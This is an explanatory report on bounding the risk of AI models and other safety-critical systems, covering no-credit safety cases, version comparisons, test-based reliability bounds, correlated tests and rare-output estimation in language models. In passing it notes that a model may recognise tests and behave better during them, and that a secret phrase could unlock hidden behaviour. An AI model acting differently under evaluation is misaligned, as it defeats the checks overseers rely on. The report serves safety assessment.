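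Touzet and colleagues find that published scenarios for advanced AI tend to cover one field at a time, such as cyberattacks or biological weapons, and rarely trace the whole chain from the source of the risk to the harm. They add that a safety case can't replace this kind of risk modeling, because its purpose is to argue for a claim, not to map every way things might go wrong. They want developers to build the risk model first and use it as an input to the safety case.

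The choice of scenarios can also exclude a whole type of harm. Suppose an analyst defines every scenario as a malicious request that the model answers. The analysis would then omit harm that builds up over many conversations with a vulnerable user, even if it set the safeguards' failure rate to 1. Ziosi and colleagues describe such a case, the suicide of a 16-year-old in April 2025 after months of separate conversations in which ChatGPT had given harmful advice.

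One response is to make a narrower claim, which needs a shorter list. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* gives the example of a system that is safe when authorised employees use it with text from internal sources. The analyst can then ignore images, strangers and the open internet. But something has to keep them out, perhaps a login system and a network barrier, and the argument now relies on both. An analyst who claims to give no credit for safeguards should check whether the conditions of use depend on any.

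Analysts can add a pessimistic allowance for a factor they cannot model, but only if they know about it. The premise that the list is complete therefore remains a judgement about how thoroughly people have looked.

### Comparing the old system with the new

In the pump example, the no-credit figure was the same before and after the new maintenance schedule, so subtracting one from the other would have given zero. A developer who updates an AI model can make the same mistake. Take an invented model that people try to misuse 2,000 times a year. Let q be the chance that the model can give useful help with an attempt, s the chance that the attempt passes the safeguards, and 0.001 the chance that useful help leads to a serious incident. The expected number of serious incidents a year is

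2,000 × q × s × 0.001 = 2qs.

With q = 0.01 and s = 0.05, this is 0.001, or one incident in 1,000 years. The developer then releases an update that has no more knowledge than the old version but whose refusals are much easier to bypass, so s rises to 0.5. The risk is now 0.01, or one incident in 100 years, a real increase of 0.009.

An analyst who distrusts the figures for s sets it to 1 for both versions. Each version's calculated risk is then 2 × 0.01 × 1 = 0.02, so the calculated increase is zero. The analyst has overstated both risks and missed a tenfold rise, because the old risk is overstated by 0.019 and the new risk by only 0.01.

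To get an upper bound on a difference, the analyst needs a high figure for the new risk and a low figure for the old one:

increase ≤ (new risk without credit) − (lower bound on the old risk).

The new risk without credit is 0.02. If nobody can defend a lower bound on the old risk, the analyst subtracts zero, because a risk cannot be negative. The reported increase is then at most 0.02, a little more than twice the real increase. With a threshold of 0.005, the analyst would rightly reject the update, but would have accepted it using simple subtraction. With a threshold of 0.015, an analyst using the repaired method would reject an update whose real increase was acceptable, and the developer would have to produce evidence about the new safeguards.

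Better knowledge of the old system helps only a little. Suppose everyone agrees that at least 3 per cent of attempts passed the old safeguards, and that the other factors are exact. The old risk was then at least 2 × 0.01 × 0.03 = 0.0006, so the increase is at most 0.02 − 0.0006 = 0.0194. This calculation gives the old safeguards as much credit as anyone could defend and the new ones none, so that any error about either will overstate the increase.

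Simple subtraction is conservative when only q rises. Suppose the safeguards stay the same, with s at 0.05, but the updated model is more capable and q rises from 0.01 to 0.03. The real risk rises from 0.001 to 0.003, an increase of 0.002. With s set to 1 for both models, the calculated risk rises from 0.02 to 0.06, an increase of 0.04, which is twenty times the real increase.

The deciding quantity is how much the safeguards stop. Each year they block 2,000 × q × (1 − s) attempts with which the model could have helped. If q′ and s′ are the values after the update, then

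real increase − calculated increase = 2q(1 − s) − 2q′(1 − s′).

Simple subtraction is therefore safe only if the safeguards block at least 19 of these attempts a year after the update, as the old safeguards did. The table adds a case in which the update changes both factors.

| Update | Blocked attempts a year | Real increase | No credit on either side | New risk without credit, minus zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
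| s from 0.05 to 0.5 | 19 → 10 | 0.009 | 0 | 0.02 |
| q from 0.01 to 0.03 | 19 → 57 | 0.002 | 0.04 | 0.06 |
| q from 0.01 to 0.015, s from 0.05 to 0.5 | 19 → 15 | 0.014 | 0.01 | 0.03 |

The last row may be the most dangerous in practice because its calculated increase of 0.01 is too low but looks like the result of a real analysis, while an increase of exactly zero might make a reviewer suspicious. A developer who wants to use simple subtraction has to show that the update does not weaken the safeguards. Leaving the safeguards unchanged does not prove this, since a new model may word its answers differently, and more of them may get past the same filter.

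Mixing the two methods is even worse. If the recorded old risk is 0.02, calculated without credit, and the developer calculates the new risk as 0.01 with credit, the update appears to have halved the risk when it has actually multiplied it by ten. The same could happen with the nuclear fire models in which Saunders and Burns tested the effect of cautious assumptions. A company that replaced a cautious assumption with a more realistic one while altering the plant could report an improvement that the alterations had not caused.

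Withholding credit also exaggerates improvements. If an update lowers q from 0.03 to 0.01 and s stays at 0.05, the real risk falls by 0.002, but the no-credit figure falls by 0.04. Some risk standards allow a company to accept a new risk if it has achieved an equal or greater reduction elsewhere. The company should count only the reduction it can be sure of. Otherwise it could justify adding a risk of 0.04 after removing only 0.002.

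### Arguments that a system is no worse than another

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* distinguishes threshold-based arguments, which show that the estimated risk is tolerable, from comparative arguments, which show that a system is no worse than a baseline. A bounding argument about total risk is threshold-based. One about an increase in risk combines both types, since the analyst compares two versions of the system and then checks the difference against a limit.

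The same work sets out a pattern for arguing that a system remains acceptably safe after an update. The pattern requires, in part, that tests find no statistically significant deterioration from the previous version. This is a weak condition, because a small test can easily miss a real deterioration. Elsewhere the work proposes a stricter condition, that the developer show with stated confidence that the new system is worse by no more than a margin fixed in advance. Only the stricter condition puts an upper bound on how much worse the new system is, as the premise about comparison requires.

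Its case study shows how easily people can confuse a level with a difference. A government team tested a process for scoring bids in which an AI model replaced one of two human reviewers. Over 200 synthetic cases, the average inconsistency was 3.0 per cent between two humans and 2.8 per cent between a human and the model, a difference of −0.2 percentage points. The case study applies its 5 per cent limit to the 2.8 per cent rather than to the difference, so a process with an inconsistency of 4.9 per cent would have passed despite being about 1.6 times as inconsistent as the human pairs. The test had no correct scores to compare against, so the figures measure agreement between reviewers, which can be high even when both are wrong.

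A comparison also inherits any fault in its baseline. In the 112 studies the work reviews, authors often claim that a system is no worse than another without saying whether anyone had shown the other to be safe. European transport regulators similarly require a new system to be at least as good overall as the existing state of the art. Ziosi and colleagues point out that AI developers choose many baselines, including human performance, an earlier state of the world, their own last model and a competitor's model.

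Some of these baselines change over time, so permitted increases in risk can compound. If each release is allowed to be 10 per cent riskier than the last, ten releases can raise the risk to 2.6 times its original level (1.1¹⁰), even though each one passes its comparison. Competitors who use each other's models as baselines can drive the risk up together in the same way. A developer can prevent this by always comparing with the same version, or by limiting the total risk as well as the increase.

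### What a change does to an existing case

After an update, a developer usually has some kind of safety case for the old version to start from. Kelly and McDermid divide the work of revising it into a damage phase, in which engineers find out which claims the change has undermined, and a recovery phase, in which they repair those claims. When a piece of evidence comes into doubt, so does every claim that rests on it, up to the top of the argument. When a condition of the argument changes, such as the operating limits of an aircraft, every claim made under that condition also comes into doubt.

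Suppose the developer's old case claimed that this version of the model would cause at most 0.02 serious incidents a year, without credit for safeguards. The update changes the version, which casts doubt on the figure for q and therefore on the claim of 0.02. The weaker safeguards do not affect this claim, because it did not rely on them. If the developer had taken credit for the safeguards and claimed 0.001, the update would have cast doubt on the figure for s as well. A no-credit argument about total risk is therefore easier to maintain when the safeguards change often.

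A margin can keep an error in one piece of evidence from undermining the claims that depend on it. In an example from Kelly and McDermid, a nuclear reactor's protection system has to respond within 5 seconds. Code analysis gives a worst case of 2.7 seconds, and the slowest response in tests is 2.4. Engineers then find a fault in the analysis tool. The test result still supports the claim by a wide margin, and if the corrected tool gives 2.9 seconds, the engineers only have to restate the analysis result. Kelly and McDermid compare such a margin to a car's crumple zone. If the invented AI model had a limit of 0.05 incidents a year on its total risk, q could rise from 0.01 to 0.025 before the no-credit argument failed.

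Their method deliberately marks everything a change might affect and leaves engineers to decide what it does affect. They recommend recording the reasons for every "no impact" decision, because a wrong one can hide the consequences of a change. Repairs need the same scrutiny, so a developer who responds to the update by adding a stricter filter has to ask again whether the filter makes human reviewers less careful.

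All this assumes that somebody notices the change. Companies often build products on a model that another firm maintains, and *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* warns that the supplier may update it without telling them. At most a tenth of the studies it reviews connect the safety case to monitoring of the deployed system. Without such monitoring, a company may keep relying on a value of q that it measured on a model its customers no longer use.

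## Upper bounds from test results

Every factor that stays in a no-credit calculation must be set at or above its true value. For the invented AI model, the analyst therefore needs an upper limit on q, the chance that the model can give useful help with an attempt at misuse. Evaluators usually get such a limit by running many tests and counting failures, meaning the events they want to bound (here, useful answers). Even the best possible result, no failures, supports only a limited claim.

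### The rule of three

Suppose n tests produce no failures, and let p be the unknown chance that a single test fails. If the tests are independent, so that one result does not change the chances for the next, a system passes all of them with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of p at which this probability falls to 5 per cent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

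For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, which gives

p ≈ 3/n.

By the rule of three, if n tests produce no failures, the upper bound on the failure probability q is about 3/n at 95 per cent confidence. To show that q is at most 1 in 10,000, a developer therefore needs about 30,000 tests without a failure. A single failure raises the bound to about 4.7/n, so the developer would then need about 47,000 tests in total. At 99 per cent confidence, the bound with no failures is 4.6/n.

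Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, explain that in classical statistics, 95 per cent confidence in a bound means that a system worse than the bound would pass every test at most 5 per cent of the time. It does not mean that a system that passed has a 95 per cent chance of meeting the bound. If the bound were 1 failure in 10,000 tests and a company submitted 100 systems that all failed slightly more often than that, about five would pass 30,000 tests, even though none of them met the bound.

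Confidence also falls when a calculation multiplies several bounds. If two factors each have a 95 per cent upper bound, the confidence that both bounds hold is only guaranteed to be at least 90 per cent. To keep 95 per cent overall, the analyst needs a 97.5 per cent bound on each factor, which is about 3.7/n.

Besides independence, the rule requires tests that are representative of real use and a reliable way to notice failures. In *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, Salako and Zhao (2022) state the first condition strictly, requiring evaluators to generate each test case with the same probability it would have in real operation. Suppose evaluators ask a model 3,000 textbook chemistry questions and get no dangerous answers. They have a bound of 1 in 1,000 for textbook questions, but none for people who rephrase a refused question twenty times, because they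 didn't test that behavior.

### Failure rates too low to test

Testing can support moderate claims. At the British nuclear plant Sizewell B, the target was at most 1 failure in 1,000 demands for the software-based protection system and 1 in 10,000 for a simpler hardwired backup. Showing with 99 per cent confidence that the systems meet these targets takes about 4,600 and 46,000 failure-free tests respectively, which is a lot of work but possible in a simulator.

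For the aviation limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion flight-hours, however, the rule of three requires three billion failure-free hours, or about 340,000 years of testing. A thousand copies running day and night would still take about 340 years. The classic references on this limit of testing are Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* and Littlewood and Strigini's *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, both from 1993. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, cite Butler and Finelli for the infeasibility of demonstrating such low failure rates and Littlewood and Strigini for the view that prior evidence can ease the problem.

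Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, asked how far self-driving cars would have to drive to demonstrate their reliability. They used the American rate for human drivers in 2013, which was 1.09 fatal events per 100 million miles. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a car does no worse, its developer needs

3 / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles

without a fatality. A fleet of 100 cars averaging 25 miles an hour around the clock would need about twelve and a half years. By then the developer would probably have changed the software many times, and a strict reading of the rule would restart the count at each change.

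When tests are too few to support a claim about a system's whole lifetime, the first claim can cover a shorter period. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) points out that an airliner type may make 100 million to a billion flights in its lifetime, while flight tests before certification might provide only about 1,000. At first, the regulator needs only enough confidence for, say, six months, when few aircraft are flying. If those months pass without a failure, they become evidence for the next six, with a larger fleet. This approach depends on limited use at the start. A developer who offers a new AI model to millions of people at once has no comparable early period, and has to limit access deliberately to create one.

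### Starting from partial beliefs

The rule of three uses only test results, but an assessor usually knows more, such as how carefully the developers worked and how similar systems have performed. Bayesian statistics can include this knowledge. The assessor chooses a *prior*, a probability distribution over the possible values of p, then updates it with the test results. Unlike the classical method, this gives a probability that the system meets the bound. But few assessors have the evidence to justify a complete distribution, and a curve chosen for mathematical convenience can introduce unintended optimism.

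In conservative Bayesian inference, which Bishop, Bloomfield and others introduced in 2011, the assessor states only the beliefs that the evidence supports, rather than a full prior. The method then uses whichever prior consistent with those beliefs gives the least confidence in the claim.

Suppose an assessor is 90 per cent confident that p is at most 10⁻⁵ and wants to claim that p is at most 10⁻⁴. Call the prior confidence θ, the stricter value ε and the claimed bound b. The least favourable prior follows from two choices:

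- The 90 per cent could lie anywhere from 0 to 10⁻⁵. Failure-free tests favour low values, so the pessimist puts all of it at 10⁻⁵, where it gains least from them.
- The other 10 per cent could lie anywhere above 10⁻⁵. The pessimist puts all of it just above 10⁻⁴, where the claim is false but the system is still as likely as possible to pass.

After n failure-free tests, Bayes' theorem gives the worst-case confidence

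C = θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − b)ⁿ].

With 10,000 tests, a system at 10⁻⁵ passes them all with probability 0.905, and one at 10⁻⁴ with probability 0.368. So

C = (0.9 × 0.905) / (0.9 × 0.905 + 0.1 × 0.368) ≈ 0.957.

The assessor reaches 95 per cent confidence after about 8,300 tests, compared with 30,000 under the rule of three. The difference comes entirely from the prior belief. If θ were 0.5 instead of 0.9, the assessor would need about 32,700 tests, slightly more than under the rule of three.

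Prior confidence also reduces the testing needed for cars. Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021), in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety, from Generalised Claims of Improvement*, considered an assessor who is already 90 per cent confident that a car has at most one fatal event in ten billion miles, a hundred times better than a human driver. To be 95 per cent confident that the car is at least as safe as a human, this assessor needs 75.5 million fatality-free miles rather than 300 million (they round the human rate to 10⁻⁸ fatal events per mile). But the assessor's prior confidence assumes most of what the test was meant to establish. The method protects against unstated assumptions, but the assessor must still justify that 90 per cent confidence.

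The method's users argue that the assessor's stated beliefs do not exclude a distribution in which the system fails at a rate of either exactly 10⁻⁵ or just over 10⁻⁴, so a sceptic could hold it without contradicting the evidence. This argument applies even if nobody believes the system must fail at one of those two rates. If the result seems absurd, the assessor can look for evidence that rules the distribution out.

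In their 2025 paper, Salako and Muhammad measured how much a prior chosen for convenience can reduce the number of tests required. They started with a uniform prior, which treats every value of p between 0 and 1 as equally likely. Under this prior, 4,602 failure-free tests are enough for 99 per cent confidence that the next 46 uses will also succeed. They then kept only the probabilities that the uniform prior assigns to p being below 10⁻⁶, between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁴, and above 10⁻⁴. The least favourable prior with these three probabilities requires 46,861 tests. The difference of about 42,000 tests comes from the smoothness of the uniform prior, for which the assessor may have had no evidence. With two failures during testing, the totals were 13,855 for the uniform prior and 75,760 for the least favourable one.

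Failures can also make a claim impossible to justify. In the same example, suppose the assessor moves the boundary between the upper two ranges from 10⁻⁴ to 3 × 10⁻⁴. After a single failure, no number of successful tests would then justify 99 per cent confidence that the system will get through 46 uses, because the worst-case prior can always leave its failure probability at 3 × 10⁻⁴, which gives it less than a 99 per cent chance of doing so.

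An assessor's confidence after a failure can also depend on whether their assumptions distinguish between types of failure. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) studies a safety monitor in a self-driving car that can either raise a false alarm or miss a hazard. As long as the monitor never fails, the distinction doesn't affect the number of tests required. But suppose it then raises one false alarm, and the assessor has assumed only that the two failure rates add up to more than some tiny minimum. In the worst case, a good monitor never raises false alarms and fails only by missing hazards. The false alarm then shows that this monitor is not a good one, so confidence drops to zero and no number of further tests can restore it. If the assessor can justify a small minimum rate for each type of failure,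 a finite number of further tests restores confidence.

An assessor whose records show only that *a* failure occurred also needs only a finite number of further tests, even under the weaker assumption. Less detailed records therefore make the system look better. A developer who logs that a model "failed" a safety test, without recording how, could gain unjustified confidence in the same way.

### Tests that fail or pass together

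All the calculations so far assume independent tests. In practice, failures often cluster, for instance because a car stays in the same fog for several miles, or because one error corrupts a program's memory and causes more. Passes can also cluster, for instance if the test cases are all easy, if the checking software misses failures, or if a model recognises tests and behaves better during them.

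Salako and Zhao include this possibility in a model with two unknowns, the overall failure rate p and the chance that a failure is followed by another. The tests are independent if the two are equal, but failures and successes come in runs if the second is higher. In the extreme case, every test has the same result as the first, so running more tests gives the assessor no new information. A system that fails 1 time in 10,000 would then have a 99.99 per cent chance of passing every test, however many there are.

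Take the assessor with 90 per cent prior confidence in 10⁻⁵, and suppose that 1 percentage point of the remaining 10 now goes to positively correlated tests. In the worst case, this is a system just above 10⁻⁴ whose tests all pass together. The confidence that p is at most 10⁻⁴ becomes:

| Failure-free tests | Certain that tests are independent | 1 per cent doubt |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.908 | 0.907 |
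| 10,000 | 0.957 | 0.950 |
| 30,000 | 0.993 | 0.979 |
| 100,000 | above 0.999 | 0.971 |
| 300,000 | above 0.999 | 0.818 |
| 1,000,000 | above 0.999 | 0.004 |

Confidence in the right-hand column rises, peaks and then collapses, even though every test passes. A system with a failure rate of 10⁻⁵ should fail about ten times in a million independent tests. If it never fails, the assessor has to seriously consider that something is wrong with the tests. In the worst case, the failure rate cannot be lower than 10⁻⁵, so a safer system cannot explain the perfect record.

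Even a small probability that tests are positively correlated can raise a bound greatly. In another example, Salako and Zhao considered 100,000 failure-free tests. The 99 per cent bound was 4.7 × 10⁻⁵ when they assumed independence, but rose to 0.1, about 2,000 times higher, when they gave positive correlation a prior probability of only 0.0035. Doubt about *negative* correlation, where failures tend to alternate with successes, made no noticeable difference in their failure-free examples.

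Two kinds of evidence prevent the collapse. One is evidence that the system may be free of faults, since a fault-free system would pass any number of tests. If the assessor is 70 per cent confident of this and gives correlated tests a 5 per cent chance, confidence in the bound levels off at about 93 per cent instead of falling to zero. That may help with a simple protection system, but Salako and Zhao do not expect perfection from the machine learning in a self-driving car. The other is a small number of failures. These show that the tests can detect failure and that the results are not all identical, so confidence can eventually approach certainty, although many more tests are needed after each failure. When there are no failures, the assessor has to check the tests, for example by planting known failures to see whether the checking software catches them.

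### Arguing that a new version is no worse

Developers who change a system would like to keep using the evidence from the old version. International standard IEC 61508, which covers safety-related electronic equipment, accepts past operation as evidence only for an identical system under identical conditions of use. Salako and colleagues consider this too severe, because old evidence is less relevant after a small change but still has some value. They ask what the old evidence supports if the assessor has some confidence that the new version is no worse.

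The answer depends on exactly what the assessor believes. Compare two statements:

1. There is a 95 per cent chance that the new version fails no more often than the old one.
2. *Whatever* the old version's failure rate, there is a 95 per cent chance that the new version's is no higher.

They sound alike, but the first allows the remaining 5 per cent to fall wherever it does most damage. In the worst case, the new version is bad exactly when the old one was excellent. A long record of safe driving by the old version makes it more likely that it was excellent, and so makes this worst case more likely too.

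The table applies the 2021 formula for the first statement to a self-driving car. The assessor is 90 per cent confident that each version has at most one fatal event in ten billion miles. The claim is that the new version, which has not been driven yet, is at least as safe as a human driver.

| Fatality-free miles by the old version | Worst-case confidence in the new version |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.895 |
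| 100 million | 0.925 |
| 460 million | 0.941 |
| 1 billion | 0.939 |
| 10 billion | 0.862 |
| 100 billion | 0.001 |

After the first safe mile, the assessor is slightly less confident than the 90 per cent held at the start. The worst-case prior included the possibility of a good new version paired with a very unsafe old one, and that mile rules out the pairing. Confidence then rises, but beyond 460 million miles, further safe miles by the old version lower confidence in the new one.

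Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Salako and Strigini (2022), in *Arguing safety of an improved autonomous vehicle from safe operation*, showed that the second statement removes both oddities. With enough safe miles by the old version, worst-case confidence in the new one approaches 95 per cent and does not later fall. The single-system formula then applies with 0.95 in place of 0.90. In the earlier example with bounds of 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁴, 10,000 failure-free tests of the new version would then give 0.979 confidence instead of 0.957. The old version's record alone can't raise confidence above 95 per cent, because it contains no information about whether the change went wrong.

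The second statement needs evidence about the particular change. It suits a system to which engineers have added an independent safety monitor, since the new version should fail only where the old one would have failed too. It also suits the repair of a known defect, with some allowance for repairs that introduce new faults. The first statement suits a replacement built by a different team using a generally better method. That team's products may be better on average, but this is weak evidence about the two systems being compared. A newly trained AI model seems closer to the replacement than to the repair, because training can alter behaviour that the developers did not mean to change.

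The same problem arises when a system's surroundings change. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) considers a car that has driven safely through the winter and will now drive in summer, when fewer trips involve rain or darkness. It uses the first kind of statement, with 90 per cent confidence that summer is no worse than winter. In its example, adding 1,000 safe winter trips to 200 safe summer trips raises confidence from 0.844 to 0.899. The formulas from the earlier papers give a much smaller increase for the same inputs, from 0.827 to 0.847, and the 2026 paper omits its proof. It also describes the benefit of winter experience as levelling off, but under this form of belief the benefit should eventually reverse.

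Deliberately hard tests offer a more direct way to carry evidence over. Suppose 1 per cent of real requests are of a difficult kind and the rest are easy, but evaluators make half of their tests difficult. If the failure rates are d for difficult requests and e for easy ones, then

failure rate in tests − failure rate in use = (0.5d + 0.5e) − (0.01d + 0.99e) = 0.49(d − e).

As long as difficult requests fail at least as often as easy ones, the failure rate in the tests is an upper bound on the failure rate in use. Salako and colleagues add the condition that test requests of each kind, difficult or easy, must resemble real requests of that kind. The evaluators also have to be right about which requests are difficult. This can be hard to judge for a learned system, since what is hard for a person may be easy for the model, and vice versa.

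### Outputs too rare to sample

Suppose a company's AI model answers 100 million requests a day. An output with a probability of 10⁻⁷ will appear about ten times a day, but the company would need 30 million failure-free tests to rule out a higher probability. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) covers probabilities between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁹, which are too small to estimate in practice by ordinary sampling.

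Unlike with cars, a developer can calculate how likely a language model is to give a particular answer without waiting for the model to give it. The model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the developer can read off the probability of each. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) explains that the probability of a complete answer is the product of these probabilities. An answer of 100 tokens, each with probability 0.9, has a probability of 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 1 in 38,000. But the developer needs the total probability of all dangerous answers, and there are too many to list.

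*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) compares two approaches on small models. In importance sampling, the analyst searches for inputs that tend to produce the rare output, samples them more often than they naturally occur, and reduces the weight of each hit to compensate. This assumes the search finds the inputs that matter most. In activation extrapolation, the analyst fits a distribution to values inside the network and extends it into the region where the rare output would occur. This assumes the unseen tail follows the same pattern as the observed values. Both did better than ordinary sampling, and importance sampling did best.

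Extrapolation can give wrong estimates when analysts treat a model's internal values as independent after a transformation that only makes them uncorrelated. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* notes that the extreme values common in language models can remain after this transformation, and reports that the resulting errors are mainly overestimates of how likely rare events are. Overestimates are the safer error in a bounding argument, but a tendency found in experiments does not guarantee that an estimate for another model will be an upper bound.

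Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, extrapolated across queries instead. They estimated the probability that each query in a sample would produce an unwanted behaviour, then studied how the largest of these probabilities grew with the size of the sample. Assuming that this growth would continue in the same regular way, they reported useful forecasts for up to 1,000 times as many queries as they had tested. Such a trend can reveal behaviour that becomes gradually more likely towards the edge of the sample, but it would miss a secret phrase that unlocks the behaviour completely if no query in the sample came close to that phrase.

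More recent methods try to reach the rare event in stages. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* writes the event's small probability as a product of larger ones. If an output has a probability of 10⁻⁹, for example, the analyst might define nine successive steps toward it, with 1 in 10 of the remaining samples getting past each one. Estimating nine probabilities of 1 in 10 takes thousands of samples instead of billions. The paper also proposes a new way to score estimates, because 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁹ are both so close to zero that ordinary squared error barely distinguishes them.

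*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to partial answers. The method uses signals from inside the model to judge which partial answers look more likely to lead to the rare event, and periodically moves its sampling budget towards them. Methods of this kind generally divide the statistical weight of a promising partial answer among its copies, so that the extra sampling does not inflate the estimate. Liu and colleagues report that this method is more efficient and reliable than direct sampling on safety-related tasks, with both small and large models. It does not require training a second model.

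These staged methods still need a good guide to which beginnings are likely to lead to the event. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) explains that the ideal guide would be the probability, at each point in an answer, that the event will eventually occur. This guide is unavailable because its value at the start of the answer is the unknown probability the analyst wants to estimate. Training a guide from ordinary samples is also hard, since an event with a probability of 10⁻⁷ occurs about once in ten million attempts. The paper therefore uses an imperfect substitute that does not have to estimate the probability itself.

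An imperfect guide can make a bounding argument understate the risk. Suppose a model can give a dangerous answer in two ways, one with probability 10⁻⁸ that the guide detects and one with probability 10⁻⁶ that it misses. Most runs of the method will find only the first and give an estimate of about 10⁻⁸, a hundred times too low. The estimates may still be right on average, because a few runs will find the second way and give a much higher figure, but an analyst who does one run will probably get the low one. The rule of three avoids this problem. It needs far more tests, but if they are independent and representative, it covers routes to failure that nobody has thought of.

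The 2026 unalignment paper also estimates the probability of an event for a single fixed input. A risk calculation requires the average over all the prompts people will send, so even with a perfect estimate for one prompt, an analyst would still need to know how often people send prompts like it and how likely the event is on other prompts.

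## How much model uncertainty a bound can absorb

A bound on risk holds only if the argument behind it is sound. The analyst may have chosen the wrong model of a cooling system, left out a scenario or made an arithmetic mistake. Doubt is the probability that at least one assumption behind the bound is false. A decision maker needs a risk figure that allows for this doubt, and when the threshold is very low, the allowance can easily be larger than the calculated risk.

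### The risk that the argument is wrong

Let x be the doubt, L the risk if the argument is sound and H the risk if it is not. The total risk is then

(1 − x)L + xH.

*Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) applies this sum to scientific reports about possible catastrophes. When scientists calculate that a catastrophe has a one in a billion chance, that figure is L. Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that their argument has a serious flaw, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of the catastrophe if the argument is flawed. The total is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the reported figure.

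Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2024), in *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*, use the same sum for safety claims. They treat L and H as upper bounds, so the total is an upper bound too, as long as the assessor does not understate x. Strigini (2025), in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, gives an example with round numbers, which are not estimates for real aircraft. Suppose 90 per cent of newly certified airliner types have at most a 10⁻⁷ chance of an accident per flight, but the other 10 per cent are much worse, at 10⁻². A passenger who knows nothing else about a new type accepts a risk of up to

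0.9 × 10⁻⁷ + 0.1 × 10⁻² ≈ 10⁻³ per flight.

This is 10,000 times the certified figure, and nearly all of it comes from xH. If further analysis lowered L to 10⁻⁹ but the doubt stayed at 10 per cent, the total would still be about 10⁻³.

A flaw in an argument could also mean that the true risk is lower than L. Ord and colleagues accept this, but point out that when L is tiny, almost any other value is higher. The possibility matters more for a no-credit bound, because the analyst has deliberately set L high and many mistakes would leave the true risk below it. H should therefore be an average over all the ways the argument could fail, including the harmless ones. A few bad cases can still dominate that average. If 99 flaws in 100 make no difference and the other leaves a risk of 1 in 10, H is about 10⁻³.

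Doubt about the model matters much less when the calculated risk is high. An extra 0.001 percentage points barely changes a risk of 10 per cent but doubles a risk of 0.001 per cent.

### The largest doubt a bound survives

A bound survives if the total risk, including doubt, is no higher than the threshold T:

(1 − x)L + xH ≤ T.

Rearranging gives L + x(H − L) ≤ T, and since H is greater than L,

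x ≤ (T − L)/(H − L).

With Strigini's values for L and H and a threshold of 10⁻⁶, the doubt must be below about 9 × 10⁻⁵, or 1 in 11,000. The table shows how this limit changes with L and H.

| L | H | Largest tolerable doubt when T = 10⁻⁶ |
|---|---|---|
| 9 × 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻² | 1 in 100,000 |
| 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻² | 1 in 11,000 |
| 0 | 10⁻² | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10⁻⁷ | 1 | 1 in 1.1 million |
| 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻⁴ | 1 in 111 |
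| 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻⁵ | 1 in 11 |

The backup pump in the nuclear example has the same L and T, measured per year. If the rival model of the separate cooling system is right, the risk is 10⁻³. The bound therefore holds only if the engineers think the rival model has less than about a 1 in 1,100 chance of being right, so considering it very unlikely may not be enough.

If the doubt is too high, an analyst can reduce it, widen the margin between L and T, or show that H is lower. Widening the margin helps if L is just below T, but lowering L further soon adds little. Even a calculated risk of zero would raise the tolerable doubt only from 1 in 11,000 to 1 in 10,000.

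A higher threshold would help more, though the analyst can rarely choose it. At Sizewell B, the original requirement for the software-based protection system was at most 1 failure in 10,000 demands. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) reports that experts could not agree that the evidence supported this with enough confidence. A review then found that the plant would still meet its overall target if the software failed once in 1,000 demands, partly because the simpler hardwired backup could support a stronger claim. The regulators accepted the weaker figure, and later tests supported it with high confidence.

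Bishop and colleagues also examine a shortcut that engineers sometimes use. They are 99 per cent confident that a system fails at most once in 100,000 demands, so they claim only 1 in 1,000 and treat that as certain. But if the engineers know nothing about the remaining 1 per cent, H could be 1, and the total risk could be as high as

0.99 × 10⁻⁵ + 0.01 × 1 ≈ 0.01,

ten times the figure they treated as certain. They would need about 99.9 per cent confidence in the stronger claim to justify the weaker one.

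Lowering H usually gives the largest improvement. In the table, when H is reduced from 10⁻² to 10⁻⁵, the bound still holds with a doubt of 1 in 11. Engineers can sometimes cap H by design, for instance by physically limiting what an AI component can do to a plant.

### How doubts add up

Few arguments have a chance of being wrong anywhere near as low as 1 in 11,000. To find a realistic figure, Ord and colleagues looked at error rates in scientific papers. A statistical model suggested that biomedical journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. In a sample from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11 per cent of statistical results contained errors, mostly from rounding and copying. These rates may not carry over to safety analysis, and many of the errors probably did not affect a conclusion. But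 they suggest that putting an argument's chance of being wrong below 1 in 1,000 needs special justification.

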